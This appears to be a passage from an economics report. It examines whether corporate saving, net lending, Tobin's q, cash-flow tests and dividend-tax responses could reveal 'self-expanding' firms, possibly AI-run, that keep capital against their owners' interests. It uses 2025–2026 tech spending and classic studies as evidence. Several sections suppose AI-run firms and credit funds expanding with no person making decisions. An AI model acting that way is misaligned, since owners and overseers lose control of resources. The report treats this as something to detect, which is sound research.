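Meta's Hyperion data center in Louisiana is a large example. Reuters' *Meta to raise $30 billion in its biggest bond sale* (2025) reports that Meta struck a $27 billion financing deal for it with the investment firm Blue Owl Capital. Mint's *Meta could get left behind in the AI arms race* (2025) describes how a special-purpose company kept the $27 billion of debt off Meta's books.

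National accounts generally record an asset with whoever bears its risks and collects its benefits. Under an operating lease, which resembles ordinary renting, that is the landlord. Under a finance lease it is the tenant, who will use the asset for most of its life, so statisticians record the tenant as having bought it with a loan. For example, a company with gross saving of 40 might want a data center costing 100, make no other investment this year and pay its first rent next year.

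| How it gets the data center | Company's saving | Company's investment | Company's net lending | Landlord's net lending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buys it and borrows the shortfall | 40 | 100 | −60 | – |
| Finance lease | 40 | 100 | −60 | 0 |
| Operating lease from a separate company | 40 | 0 | +40 | −100 |

The last row shows a cash-rich company that invests nothing, even though it will occupy the same data center. Whether the corporate total changes depends on the landlord's sector. If the landlord is a nonfinancial corporation, its −100 and the company's +40 sum to −60, as in the other rows. If it is a partnership, or a limited liability company taxed as one, American statisticians would normally place it in a separate sector for noncorporate business. Nonfinancial corporations would then appear to lend 40 during a building boom. The private credit funds and insurers that hold the landlord's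 debt appear as lenders in the financial sector.

The effect continues in later years because rent on an operating lease counts as a purchased input, which lowers the company's value added and therefore its saving. An AI-run firm that rented everything could expand its operations greatly while its own accounts showed modest saving and hardly any investment.

Finance leases create the opposite problem for anyone who relies on company cash flows. Epoch AI leaves them out of its capital spending figures because they involve little cash at signing. Microsoft reported $45.2 billion of capital spending for the September quarter, but its operating cash flow exceeded its free cash flow by only $39.4 billion. New finance leases probably account for much of the gap. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, described leasing as a form of financing the company already used, according to Eastern Eye's *Microsoft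 raises £19bn in bonds to fund AI expansion* (2026).

### How much of this appears in the national totals?

The boom is clearest in investment. American business investment grew at an annual rate of 21.8% in the third quarter of 2026, its third straight quarter of double-digit growth, according to Commerce Department figures reported in HeadTopics' *米国2026年7-9月期GDP改定値、AI関連消費と設備投資で4.3%増に上方修正* (2026).

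Corporate profits also reached an annual rate of $4.8 trillion in the second quarter of 2026, their largest share of the economy since the 1940s, while labor's share was the lowest since the 1950s. These figures are from the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis, as reported in Kommersant's *Прибыль американских компаний достигла рекорда с 1940-х годов* (2026). The profit figure is measured before payouts to shareholders, so it doesn't show how much companies kept.

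The change in saving is much harder to attribute. Net saving by nonfinancial corporations was about 16% higher in 2025 than in 2023, but it swings widely from year to year. The five companies' rough gross saving rose by $118 billion between the two nine-month periods, or about $157 billion at an annual rate. Ordinary yearly swings in net saving could hide an increase of that size.

Net lending should be more revealing, since the five companies went from a surplus to a deficit. Their rough net lending fell by $161 billion, or about $215 billion at an annual rate. FRED's *Nonfinancial Corporate Business; Net Lending (+) or Borrowing (-) (Capital Account)* (2025) shows the whole sector's net lending falling from an annual rate of $449 billion in the third quarter of 2024 to $71 billion two quarters later. This much larger drop came while the five companies still had plenty of free cash flow.

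Net lending is also hard to measure. Statisticians calculate it from the capital account, as saving minus investment, and from the financial account, as the financial assets a sector acquires minus the debts and shares it issues. The two results should match. For the second quarter of 2025, the capital account gave net lending of $165 billion at an annual rate, while FRED's *Nonfinancial Corporate Business; Net Lending (+) or Borrowing (-) (Financial Account) (IMA)* (2025) gave net borrowing of $424 billion. The gap of $589 billion is nearly three times the five companies' swing.

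More recent quarters are inconclusive. FRED's *Nonfinancial Corporate Business; Net Lending (+) or Borrowing (-) (Financial Account), Transactions* (2026) shows net borrowing of $222 billion in the third quarter of 2025, then net lending of $220 billion and $205 billion in the next two quarters. These quarterly amounts are not seasonally adjusted. Net borrowing totaled $99 billion over calendar 2025, but the four quarters to March 2026 show net lending of $50 billion. Over those four quarters, American nonfinancial corporations as a whole were net lenders even though the companies in the largest investment boom were using up their cash.

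National totals alone would show that investment was growing fast and profits were high, but not that five companies had stopped funding their growth from their own earnings. That last fact seems the most useful for distinguishing these companies from self-expanding firms.

### Can lenders and shareholders still refuse?

A company that funds itself from its own earnings can keep growing without asking outsiders for money. Once it spends more than it earns and has used up its reserves, it has to raise money from lenders or buyers of new shares, who can refuse or demand better terms.

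In autumn 2026 investors were using this power selectively. Microsoft sold $25 billion of bonds in late October and attracted orders for 4.6 times as much. Even so, Smith and colleagues note that it paid a larger premium over government bonds on its 30-year debt than Procter & Gamble, whose credit rating is lower. Oracle calmed its investors by promising to add just $10 billion of gross debt through its 2030 fiscal year, and Meta turned to selling shares. "The market remains open for issuance, but not for everybody," a portfolio manager told them. *Amazon sinks as AI spending eclipses fastest cloud growth in five years* (2026) reports that Alphabet's shares fell 12% in one day, their largest percentage fall ever. Building continued nonetheless, and Jassy told analysts the same week that Amazon would spend "meaningfully more" in 2027.

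Some investors approve of the spending. In April 2026 Dylan Patel, head of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, predicted that Google's free cash flow would be about zero in 2027. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Semianalysis CEO* (2026), he meant this as praise, since he considers Google and Amazon the best allocators of capital in history. Shareholders who agree with him would want Google to keep all its cash.

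Most of the building could go ahead even if all outsiders refused at once to provide new money. If the five companies kept paying dividends, left their reserves alone and bought back no shares, they would have to cut capital spending by $51 billion over nine months, or about 9%. Amazon would have to cut much more, since its operating cash flow did not cover 44% of its capital spending in the September quarter. The off-balance-sheet projects would also stop, and old debts would fall due.

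In the telecom boom of the late 1990s, by contrast, many of the newer carriers had little cash flow of their own and borrowed heavily to lay fiber-optic cable. When investors lost confidence, spending collapsed, and Global Crossing and WorldCom filed for bankruptcy in 2002. Outsiders could therefore stop the expansion, although the cable stayed in the ground for others to use. The current companies spend a larger share of their cash flow than companies did in the dot-com boom, according to Goldman Sachs analysts cited in Finviz's *AI Overdrive*, but their cash flow is also far larger. A test based on outside finance would have worked well on the carriers, but it works less well on companies rich enough to expand without it.

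Borrowing doesn't rule out self-expanding capital either. Lenders care about being repaid, and they don't much mind who runs a company or whether its shareholders ever receive anything. A firm that never pays a dividend may even look safer to them, because the profits it keeps protect their loans. An AI-run or ownerless firm could therefore go on borrowing as long as it paid its interest. A company may also borrow when it has no need to, as Microsoft did while holding $64.5 billion in cash and short-term investments.

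New shares are better evidence than debt. Shares have no repayment date, so investors will normally buy them only if they expect the company to reward them eventually, or expect to sell to someone who does. But the new owners may have little control. Meta's plan to raise $97.5 billion includes up to $60 billion of gradual share sales, to begin after a new class of non-voting shares starts trading. Investors can decline to buy such shares, but those who do buy them get no vote on how the company uses the money.

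The plan may also never bring in the full amount. When Meta announced the offering, it said it had not settled the terms of the $60 billion program and might not launch it. The common share sale, which was increased to $25 billion, brings in no cash at first because banks sell borrowed shares and Meta is paid later. Someone applying the test should therefore count money received rather than amounts announced.

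### When the test would stop working

Outside finance is informative only if the outsiders judge a project independently. Nvidia, which sells Meta chips, agreed to invest $3 billion in Meta's offering. Nvidia's human managers may well expect a good return, but the company also gains when Meta buys more chips, so its willingness to invest is weaker evidence that the spending is worthwhile.

In a more extreme version, AI systems would run both the lenders and the borrowers. An AI-run credit fund lends to an AI-run data-center operator, which buys from an AI-run chip maker, which deposits its profits with the fund. Each firm depends on outside finance and could be refused it, but no person makes any of the decisions. The sector accounts would show financial companies lending to nonfinancial ones, as they do now. To tell the cases apart, a researcher would need to know who makes the fund's decisions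 and whose savings it lends. The source of the savings matters because even an AI-run fund would eventually have to pay people if it invested their pensions.

The test would also no longer apply if the companies went back to funding themselves, which could happen soon. Analysts expect Alphabet's free cash flow to stay negative until the quarter ending in September 2027, Asianet Newsable reports. Oracle expects its own to turn positive in the second half of its 2028 fiscal year, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Unveils $25 Billion Debt Spree To Fuel AI Dominance* (2026). If the five companies' operating cash flow grew another 23% while capital spending stayed level, they would have about $111 billion of free cash flow over the next comparable nine months and could build at the current pace without borrowing.

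How the five companies use any recovery in free cash flow would be more revealing than their borrowing. In the first nine months of 2025 they paid out about four-fifths of their combined free cash flow through dividends and buybacks. If payouts recovered along with free cash flow, this would look like an ordinary investment boom in which shareholders had agreed to wait for their returns. If the companies instead found new ways to spend every additional dollar, year after year, there would be more reason to suspect that they had become self-expanding. Even that wouldn't show that AI systems were in charge, since Amazon's managers and shareholders have accepted years without any payout. The comparison also can't begin until free cash flow recovers.

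### If the boom changes the economy for good

Even an ordinary boom may change the economy permanently, so waiting for this one to end may not distinguish it from self-expanding capital. *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (Caballero, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, models a boom that permanently shifts income toward human owners who save a great deal.

In his model, AI capital does work that people used to do, and the owners of capital receive the income from it. If α is conventional capital's share of income and N is the total amount of labor, with human labor counted as 1 and AI labor added to it, workers receive this share of income:

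Workers' share = (1 − α) ÷ N

If α is one third, workers get two thirds of income before AI arrives. When AI systems supply as much labor as people do, N is 2 and workers get one third. Their wages still end up higher than at the start, because each worker has more conventional equipment.

The owners, meanwhile, value wealth for its own sake, so their desire to save increases as they get richer and they accept a lower return. Once their wealth W has settled down, the return R they require is

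R = ρ ÷ (1 + θW)

where ρ measures impatience and θ how strongly they want wealth. If ρ is 5% and θW is 0.25, they require 4%. If their wealth then quadruples, they require only 2.5%.

Ordinarily, each additional machine earns less than the one before, so investment eventually stops being profitable. In Caballero's model, AI labor and conventional equipment grow together over a long stretch, and the income from each unit of capital stays constant while the required return keeps falling. The economy can therefore settle at a low level of capital or at a much higher one. Investors with accurate expectations would leave it at the low level. It reaches the high level only if investors temporarily overestimate returns, which raises Tobin's q (the market value of capital relative to its replacement cost) and therefore investment. If they discover their mistake late enough, the capital can sustain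 itself even after prices fall; otherwise the economy returns to the low level.

The transition to a permanently higher capital share of income would look a lot like 2026. Investment would surge, and owners would consume less to pay for it, as Alphabet's and Meta's shareholders have in effect done by forgoing buybacks. Capital's share would then stay high even though people owned everything and no AI system made decisions. Anyone who expected an ordinary boom to fade would mistake this for AI-controlled capital accumulation.

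Caballero's model suggests that net saving could tell the two apart. At the high level, capital has stopped growing and the owners consume the entire return on their wealth. Gross saving is large because worn-out capital has to be replaced, but net saving is zero. Self-expanding firms would keep adding to their capital, so their net saving would stay positive and keep rising. In a real economy that grows for other reasons, net saving would remain somewhat above zero in both cases, and the useful comparison would be between the growth of corporate capital and the growth of what people consume. The model doesn't separate companies from their owners, so it can't predict whether the saving would appear in corporate or household accounts.

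The difference between gross and net saving is particularly large for data centers. About three quarters of Microsoft's capital spending in the September quarter went to short-lived equipment, mainly processors. If this equipment lasts five years, a company that owns $100 billion of it must spend $20 billion a year to stay the same size.

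## Can Tobin's q and cash-flow tests find capital retained beyond profitable uses?

Corporate saving figures show how much companies keep, but not whether their shareholders would have been better off with the money. Economists studied this question long before AI systems could run a company, because human managers may also want to enlarge a company at its owners' expense. Their main tool is Tobin's q, a firm's market value divided by the cost of replacing its capital. They also measure how much a firm's investment changes with its cash flow. Either tool would be useful here if it could identify capital accumulated for its own sake.

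### Two firms that each reinvest 100

Suppose two firms each keep 100 of profit and spend it on equipment that never wears out. Their shareholders could earn 8% a year on other investments of similar risk, so they require 8% from these firms. The first firm's equipment earns 4 a year. An investor who wants 8% would pay only 50 for it (4 ÷ 0.08), so the firm has turned 100 of its shareholders' money into 50. The second firm's equipment earns 16 a year, so it is worth 200.

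The new equipment therefore has a q of 0.5 in the first firm and 2 in the second. Both firms have added the same amount to corporate saving, but only the first has retained too much in the economist's sense, because its shareholders would have preferred a dividend of 100. The second firm's shareholders gain 100 because it kept the money.

Adding the firms' figures together hides the problem. Their new equipment cost 200 and is worth 250, so its combined q is 1.25, which makes the investment look profitable. A q for the whole corporate sector could stay above one while many firms wasted their shareholders' money, so a researcher would need data on individual firms.

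The reasoning behind q goes back to John Maynard Keynes, who saw no sense in building a new business for more than it would cost to buy a similar existing one. Erickson and Whited (2000), in *Measurement Error and the Relationship between Investment and q*, set out the modern version. Expanding costs a firm more than the price of the equipment, since it also has to install the machines and reorganize its work, and these costs rise with the speed of expansion. The firm should keep investing until the full cost of another unit of capital equals what that unit will add to its value. Under a common assumption about how the extra costs rise, this gives a simple equation:

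Investment ÷ capital = a + b × q

Here a and b are constants. Nothing else should matter for investment once q is known, because q already reflects everything that affects the profits from new capital. So a firm that has more cash this year shouldn't invest more unless its opportunities have also improved.

### When the share price is a good guide

The q in this equation is marginal q, the value that one more dollar of capital would add. Nobody can observe it directly, and according to *Estimating Marginal Q* (2016), researchers have widely used average q instead. Average q is the value of all the firm's existing capital divided by its replacement cost.

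Hayashi (1982), in *Tobin's Marginal q and Average q*, worked out when the two are equal. The firm must sell in a perfectly competitive market, where it can't affect prices. It must also have constant returns to scale, so that doubling everything it uses doubles its output, and its costs of expanding must grow in the same proportion. The next factory is then worth as much as the average existing one. The share price measures that value correctly only if investors also judge the firm's prospects correctly.

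A drug company with a patent breaks Hayashi's conditions. Suppose its factory would cost 100 to replace and the company is worth 300, because nobody else may sell the drug. It spends 100 on a second factory, but most patients who need the drug already get it, so the company's value rises by only 50. Marginal q is 0.5, so the factory was a waste of money, but average q is still 350 ÷ 200 = 1.75. *Tobin's q, Economic Rents, and the Optimal Stock of Capital* argues more generally that marginal and average q can differ when the return on capital varies with the scale of production. A technology company with a very profitable older business could likewise have a high average q even if its new data centers lost money.

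Capital that doesn't appear in the accounts also distorts q. Erickson and Whited point out that a firm's market value includes assets such as human capital and goodwill, which researchers usually can't measure well enough to subtract. Suppose a software company has buildings worth 50, has spent 150 on developing its programs, and has a market value of 160. Its q is 3.2 if only the buildings count as capital, but 0.8 if the programs count too. If half of the programs are obsolete, capital falls to 125 and q is 1.28. Researchers who include intangible capital in both investment and q can explain investment considerably better, but they still have to estimate how fast that capital loses value. For a company whose main asset is a trained AI model, q could be above or below one depending on that estimate.

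Processors cause a similar difficulty. Suppose a company bought processors for 100 two years ago and its books now value them at 60, but new ones with the same performance cost 30. If the market values the business at 45, its q is 0.75 using book value and 1.5 using replacement cost.

### Why managers might keep too much

*Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers* (Jensen, 1986) gives the best-known explanation of why a firm would behave like the one that turned 100 into 50. Managers control more resources in a larger firm, and their pay tends to rise with its sales. Many firms reward middle managers with promotions, which requires a steady supply of new positions. Keeping cash in the firm also lets managers fund projects without raising money from investors, who would examine their plans.

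Jensen expects the conflict to be worst in firms with a lot of free cash flow. He means the cash left after a firm has funded every project that earns at least the return its investors require. The accounting measure used for the technology companies in the previous section instead subtracts all capital spending, whatever the projects earn. Suppose a firm's operations bring in 100, and it spends 30 on projects that earn the required return and 70 on projects that don't. Its free cash flow is zero in its accounts and 70 in Jensen's sense. Jensen's figure is harder to calculate because company reports don't show which projects earn the required return.

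His main example is the American oil industry. Crude oil prices rose tenfold between 1973 and the late 1970s. Consumption then fell, which left the companies with high profits and too much capacity. They kept spending heavily on exploration, although the average return was below the cost of capital. According to estimates Jensen cites, what they found was worth from under 60 cents to 90 cents for every dollar they spent. They also bought businesses they knew little about. Mobil acquired a retailer, and Exxon acquired a maker of office equipment. Jensen notes that the average productivity of the industry's resources had risen while their marginal productivity had fallen. The oil companies were therefore in much the same position as the drug company with its second factory.

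Jensen thought debt could restrain such managers. They can easily break a promise of higher dividends, but lenders can take the firm to bankruptcy court if it doesn't pay their interest. A takeover can also end the waste. Shareholders gained over $17 billion from three of the oil mergers that followed.

Jensen was less worried about fast-growing firms that have very profitable projects and no free cash flow, because they regularly have to ask investors for money. A profitable self-expanding firm also has very profitable projects, but it can fund them from its own earnings and avoid asking investors. As long as its projects stay that profitable, it has no free cash flow in Jensen's sense, and his theory gives no reason to call its retention wasteful.

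### Do firms invest because they have cash?

If Hayashi's conditions held and firms could raise money as cheaply as they could use their own, cash flow would not help predict investment once q was known. Fazzari, Hubbard and Petersen (1988), in *Financing Constraints and Corporate Investment*, tested this on 422 American manufacturers from 1970 to 1984. They grouped the firms by the share of income paid out as dividends and estimated how much investment rose with each extra dollar of cash flow, holding q constant.

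| | Paid out under 10% in at least 10 years | Paid out 10–20% in at least 10 years | All others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | 49 | 39 | 334 |
| Average share of income retained | 94% | 83% | 58% |
| Real sales growth per year | 13.7% | 8.7% | 4.6% |
| Average q | 3.8 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Median q | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Extra investment per extra dollar of cash flow | 46 cents | 36 cents | 23 cents |

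Fazzari and colleagues concluded that the firms that retained the most earnings had trouble raising outside money. Managers know more about their firm than investors do, so investors worry that a firm selling new shares is selling them for more than they are worth. They demand a discount, which makes outside money expensive even for good firms. The high-retention firms tended to issue shares when their q was unusually high, as we would expect if they sold only when investors would pay a good price.

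The 49 firms in the table that retained nearly all their profit had the highest q and grew about three times as fast as the largest group, so they seem to have had good uses for the money. However, the sample favors successful firms. Fazzari and colleagues included only firms whose real sales grew over the period, so the table leaves out any firm that retained all its profit, wasted it and shrank. They also took the firms from an investment database that added companies once they became interesting to its subscribers, and only 10 of the 49 were in it by 1973.

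Kaplan and Zingales (1997), in *Do Investment-Cash Flow Sensitivities Provide Useful Measures of Financing Constraints?*, read the annual reports of the same 49 firms. In 85% of the firm-years, they found no evidence that a lack of money had limited investment. Investment was also more sensitive to cash flow at the 19 firms that never seemed short of money. It rose by 70 cents per extra dollar of cash flow at those firms, compared with 34 cents at the 22 that had probably been constrained in at least one year.

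They also showed that theory doesn't require the most constrained firms to be the most sensitive. If outside money gets more expensive as a firm raises more of it, and each further project earns less than the last, an extra dollar of the firm's own cash raises its investment by

c ÷ (c + f)

where c is how quickly the cost of outside money rises and f is how quickly the return on further projects falls. A firm with plenty of cash has already carried out its best projects, and the returns on those that remain may fall only slowly. Suppose c is 1 for both a poor firm and a rich one, while f is 3 for the poor firm and 1 for the rich one. An extra dollar then raises investment by 25 cents at the poor firm and 50 cents at the rich one.

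Hewlett-Packard is their most striking case. It told shareholders in its 1982 annual report that it funded itself mostly from its own operations and that this policy had never constrained its growth. Yet over the whole period, its investment rose by $1.15 for each extra dollar of cash flow. We would expect roughly the same from a self-expanding firm that spends whatever it earns on itself, but Hewlett-Packard's human managers preferred to fund the company that way.

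Erickson and Whited propose that errors in measuring q can make cash flow appear to drive investment, even when firms have enough money and no preference for using their own. Suppose two firms both have a measured q of 1.5, but true marginal q is 2 for one and 1 for the other. The firm with better prospects invests more, and because its existing products also sell well, it has more cash. A researcher who relies on measured q will think that the two firms have equal opportunities and that the extra cash caused the extra investment.

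Erickson and Whited studied 737 American manufacturers from 1992 to 1995 and estimated that true marginal q accounted for just over 40% of the variation in measured q. They corrected for this measurement error by using additional features of the data, such as the skewness of the distributions. After the correction, cash flow had a small and statistically insignificant effect on investment, even at firms that seemed likely to have trouble raising money, and q explained on average more than twice as much of the variation in investment as before. The article's library record lists a 2010 erratum, so anyone using the exact figures should check them against it.

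Tobin's q may work better on more recent data. Andrei, Mann and Moyen study why investment now tracks market values more closely, including in research-intensive industries with large intangible assets, and attribute this to a learning mechanism that they separate from measurement error. That would be encouraging for applying q to AI companies. But investment can track share prices closely and still be wasteful if the prices are wrong. In the boom that Caballero models, the investment looks justified by q because investors are mistaken.

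Even a real effect of cash flow on investment is ambiguous, because it could come from good firms that can't raise enough money or from wasteful firms that have too much. In *Marginal q, Tobin's q, cash flow, and investment*, Gugler tests both explanations on 560 American companies between 1977 and 1996. Marginal q should separate them in principle, though nobody can observe it. A firm that is short of money still has projects worth more than they cost, while an overspending firm invests in projects worth less than they cost.

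### Firms that won money in court

One way around the problem is to find firms that received cash for reasons unrelated to their current opportunities. Blanchard, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer (1994), in *What do firms do with cash windfalls?*, looked for such firms in court cases. They started with 110 companies that won or lost awards between 1980 and 1986, and dropped those whose award might be connected to their prospects, for instance because the company still made the product in dispute. After further exclusions, mainly of small awards, they had 11 winners.

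One of the 11 firms, the telephone equipment maker San/Bar, received $8.9 million after taxes and legal fees over unfair practices by AT&T in the 1970s, equal to 46% of its assets. The products in question had been discontinued, so the money didn't make investing in them more attractive. The median award among the 11 firms was 22% of assets. Their median q was just 0.52, or 0.35 if share prices already fully reflected the award.

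Managers who served their shareholders would have had little reason to put this money into their existing business. If investors were well informed, the managers should have returned the cash to them. If investors had been unwilling to fund the firm because they lacked information, the managers might have used some of the award to close or sell failing divisions, which is expensive, but they should still have returned most of the rest.

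Blanchard and colleagues found behavior broadly inconsistent with the explanation based on well-informed investors, and thought the other explanation fit only with considerable stretching. They concluded that managers were trying to secure the "long-run survival and independence of the firms with themselves at the helm". This finding comes closer than any other research on retention to what people fear from AI-run firms. All of these firms had human managers, but if an AI system had spent an award for the same purpose, observers might well have blamed the AI.

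However, the study is small and its firms are unusual. Several were losing money, and managers of struggling firms may be especially keen to hold on to cash. Blanchard and colleagues also had to use average q in place of marginal q, an assumption they call standard but not necessarily safe.

### Would a self-expanding firm fail these tests?

Suppose an AI-run firm earns 16% a year on its capital and reinvests all of it. Shareholders expect this to continue for ten years, after which the firm will sell its capital for what it cost and pay them the proceeds. By then, 100 of capital will have grown to 441, which is worth 204 today to someone who requires 8% a year. The firm's q is therefore about 2, so this productive, self-expanding firm easily passes the test even though it will pay no dividend for a decade. A firm with human managers and the same prospects would have the same q.

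It could fail if investors came to doubt that they would ever be paid. If they think they have a 40% chance of receiving the proceeds and expect nothing otherwise, the same 100 of capital is worth about 82 to them and q is 0.82, although the machines are as productive as before.

High profits combined with a low q are therefore a more specific warning than a low q alone. They could mean that the firm's capital is productive but its owners aren't expected to benefit. The combination can also have ordinary causes, such as investors expecting competitors to drive profits down or a controlling family to take the money for itself. The warning also depends on investors recognizing the danger. If they wrongly believe they will be paid in ten years, q stays at 2.

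An ownerless firm has no q if nobody can buy its shares. The two insurance brokers from the first section own all of each other's shares, so no outside investor puts a price on them. If an ownerless firm had bonds, their price would reflect whether investors expected it to pay its debts, but not what it would do with the rest of its money. A researcher could still compare the firm's return with what similar capital earns elsewhere. A low return would mean that society could have used the resources better, but the firm would have no shareholders to harm. A missing share price is weak evidence that a firm is ownerless, because ordinary family companies often lack one too.

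Cash-flow sensitivity doesn't reliably show whether a firm is retaining capital beyond profitable uses. A self-expanding firm that never raised outside money and invested everything it earned would have a sensitivity of one. But Hewlett-Packard's was higher, and a high figure can also result from expensive outside finance, cash flow that reflects good opportunities, or managers who overspend. An AI-run firm with reserves or a reliable lender could keep its investment steady when its cash flow changed, so its sensitivity would be close to zero.

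AI control might improve a firm's results on these tests. An AI system has no salary that grows with sales and no need to create positions for middle managers, so several of Jensen's reasons for overexpansion wouldn't apply to it. If its developers got it to serve shareholders, it might reject bad projects that a human manager would approve. The firm would then score better than its human-run competitors, even if no person could overrule the system.

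### When a low q is worth investigating

The tests are more useful for finding listed firms that deserve a closer look. Suppose a firm has a q of 0.6 and keeps adding to its capital every year. It could buy back shares instead, which would give its remaining shareholders a dollar of capital for 60 cents. Managers can misjudge projects, but a mistake becomes a less convincing explanation if the firm keeps expanding for years after investors have marked down its value. Researchers should look for firms that had the cash to pay their shareholders but expanded instead, and they shouldn't count investment that only replaces worn-out equipment.

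The cutoff shouldn't be exactly one. Because taxes can favor retention, shareholders may want the firm to fund even projects worth slightly less than they cost. Fazzari and colleagues give the lowest acceptable q for a project funded from retained profit as

(1 − tax rate on dividends) ÷ (1 − tax rate on capital gains)

With rates of 40% and 20%, the cutoff is 0.75. A firm would then be right to keep the money if its marginal q were 0.8, but not if it were 0.6. Errors in measuring intangible capital or the replacement cost of processors can easily be larger than this adjustment, so a q just below the cutoff is weak evidence that a firm is retaining too much.

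Share prices can reveal more when a firm announces new spending. Jensen cites research showing that between 1975 and 1981, oil companies' shares tended to fall after announcements of more exploration, while industrial firms' shares tended to rise after announcements of more investment. Suppose a company unexpectedly announces that it will spend $10 billion of its cash on data centers, and its market value falls by $4 billion. Investors apparently think the data centers will be worth $6 billion, which implies a marginal q of about 0.6, even if the company's average q is 3.

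This works only if the announcement contains no other news. Alphabet's record one-day fall in autumn 2026 can't be attributed to its AI spending alone, because the company had just reported its quarterly results.

A firm's stage of life also helps identify excess retention. According to *Agency Cost of Free Cash Flow, Capital Allocation, and Payouts*, a reassessment of Jensen's argument, firms mature enough to pay out cash, those in the "distribution phase", dominate public stock markets by both value and earnings. A very large firm that still paid out nothing would therefore be unusual, but not necessarily suspicious, as Amazon is such a firm.

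If a large firm made no payouts and its q stayed well below the cutoff for years, someone should be able to profit by buying it and stopping the expansion, as happened in the oil industry. If nobody bid, the reason might be that a founder holds most of the votes and refuses to sell, or that the firm has no outside shareholders from whom anyone could buy control.

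## Does a payout response to a tax change show that owners are in control?

A firm with no outside shareholders has no share price, so Tobin's q can't show whether it is keeping money its owners would rather have. But its owners still pay tax on their dividends. When a government changes that tax, the owners gain or lose, while the firm's machines, customers and cash stay the same. If the firm then changes its dividend, whoever sets it is apparently taking the owners' interests into account. A firm run only to grow would have no obvious reason to react.

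This suggests we could test for firms that no longer serve people by checking whether payouts change when only the shareholders' own tax changes. Economists have studied several such tax changes for other reasons, and their results show how far we could trust the test.

### When waiting saves tax

Suppose a firm has 100 of profit. It can pay a dividend now, or invest the money at 5% and pay the dividend next year. Its shareholder can also earn 5% elsewhere, and the tax on dividends is 40%. By next year she has:

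- If the firm pays now: 100 × (1 − 0.4) × 1.05 = 63
- If the firm pays next year: 100 × 1.05 × (1 − 0.4) = 63

The two lines multiply the same numbers in a different order, so they match at any constant tax rate. Waiting doesn't avoid the tax, because the state takes 40% either way.

She is no longer indifferent if she expects the tax rate to change. If she expects it to fall to 30% next year, waiting gives her 100 × 1.05 × 0.7 = 73.5, and she would prefer the money now only if she could earn more than 22.5% on it elsewhere. If she expects it to rise to 50%, waiting gives her only 52.5, so she will want the dividend now.

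Even when the dividend tax is constant, a firm can retain much of its profit because other taxes favor keeping money in the firm. If the firm pays 25% tax on its investment income and its owner pays 40% on hers, including dividends, a 5% return is worth 3.75% after tax inside the firm and 3% outside it. Starting with 100 in the firm, she would have about 125 after 20 years if the firm kept the money until then and 108 if it paid her at the start. She may also be able to take the money out with less tax than a dividend would incur, for example by selling shares if gains are taxed at a lower rate.

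### The old and new views

Economists disagree about whether dividend taxes also reduce investment. *Dividend Taxes and Corporate Behavior* (Chetty and Saez, 2004) describes two views, which differ over where a firm gets the money for its next project.

On the "old view", firms fund new investment by issuing shares. Suppose investors put 100 into a project and want 6 a year after tax. With a dividend tax of 40%, the project has to earn 10 a year. If the tax falls to 20%, it only has to earn 7.5. More projects go ahead, and profits and dividends rise in the long run.

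On the "new view", the firm funds investment from profits it already has. If it pays out 100, the shareholder gets 60 after tax at 40%. If it invests the 100, earns 6 a year and pays that out, she gets 3.6 a year after tax, which is 6% of the 60 she gave up. If she requires a 6% return, the project therefore needs to earn only 6%, at any constant tax rate. A permanent tax change affects how much the state collects, but not investment or dividends.

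If the new view is right, the test can miss owner control, because a firm that does exactly what its shareholders want won't respond to a permanent tax change. It will respond to a change that people see coming or expect to be reversed.

Israel has made both permanent and temporary tax changes. According to *Capital Taxation, Income Shifting, and Retained Earnings*, a permanent tax rise of five percentage points in 2012 immediately more than doubled reported dividend income but caused no lasting shift in dividends. The surge is consistent with owners hurrying to take money out at the old rate. When temporary tax relief expired after 2017, dividends fell sharply and firms kept more of their earnings, possibly because they expected similar relief in the future.

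In a more recent example, Brazil began taxing dividends in 2026 for the first time since 1996. According to The Brazilian Report's *Ahead of new income tax rules, firms front-load dividends*, companies listed in São Paulo announced at least 68 billion reais ($12.4 billion) of dividends and similar payments in the last quarter of 2025, roughly half of it as "extraordinary" dividends. Paying early lowers corporate saving before the tax begins and can make retention look unusually high afterward. An analyst comparing the two periods might think companies had started hoarding profits, when they had recently paid out a great deal to shareholders.

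### Taxes that fall on the firm

The test needs a tax that shareholders pay, because even a firm run without regard for people would respond to a tax on the firm itself. For example, in 1936 the United States introduced a surtax that companies paid on profits they didn't distribute. Its rate rose with the share of profit a company kept.

With a 20% surtax on retained profit, for example, a firm that keeps another dollar has 80 cents left to invest. Most owners would rather receive the whole dollar as a dividend, unless the firm has very good uses for the 80 cents or their own tax on the dividend is high. A self-expanding firm would pay the surtax, since it would rather invest 80 cents than nothing. Retaining profit despite a heavy surtax therefore looks like a promising sign of such a firm.

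A good firm that can't raise money elsewhere would also keep its profits and pay the surtax. *Tax Policy, Internal Finance, and Investment* (Calomiris and Hubbard, 1995) uses firms' surtax rates to estimate how much more outside money cost them than their own. Holding investment opportunities constant, investment followed cash flow at firms with high surtax rates but not at other firms. This is a better way to identify firms short of outside money than grouping them by dividends, because firms had to pay the surtax to retain profits. But a firm pursuing growth for its own sake would also have paid the surtax and invested whatever cash it had.

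Hubbard and Reiss (1989), in *Corporate Payouts and the Tax Price of Corporate Retentions*, found that firms also responded by manipulating their expenses in the short term and delaying recognition of revenue. They point out that a law requiring managers to pay out free cash flow would have to get managers to reveal which cash is free. Any attempt to force AI-run firms to pay out money would face the same difficulty.

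The newer American tax on share buybacks, 1% of their value since 2023, also falls on the company, so a firm that bought back fewer shares because of it might be protecting its own cash. A company can also respond to a dividend tax by switching from dividends to buybacks while paying out the same total. A researcher who counted only dividends would mistake that switch for a cut in payouts. Of the listed American firms that the Economics Observatory examined for 2022, roughly half preferred buybacks, 10% preferred dividends and 40% used both.

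### The American tax cut of 2003

In January 2003 the Bush administration proposed cutting the tax individuals pay on dividends. The law that followed in late May lowered the top rate from 35% to 15%, retroactive to the start of the year. Chetty and Saez studied how companies listed on American stock exchanges responded, excluding financial firms and utilities because regulation affects their dividends.

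Twenty companies paid more than half of all dividends, so the total was too erratic to rely on. Chetty and Saez also counted the firms that began paying regular dividends. An average of 4.3 firms a quarter did so in the six quarters before 2003, compared with 29 in the next six. They estimate, by adding up the changes firm by firm, that the tax cut raised regular dividends by about 20%.

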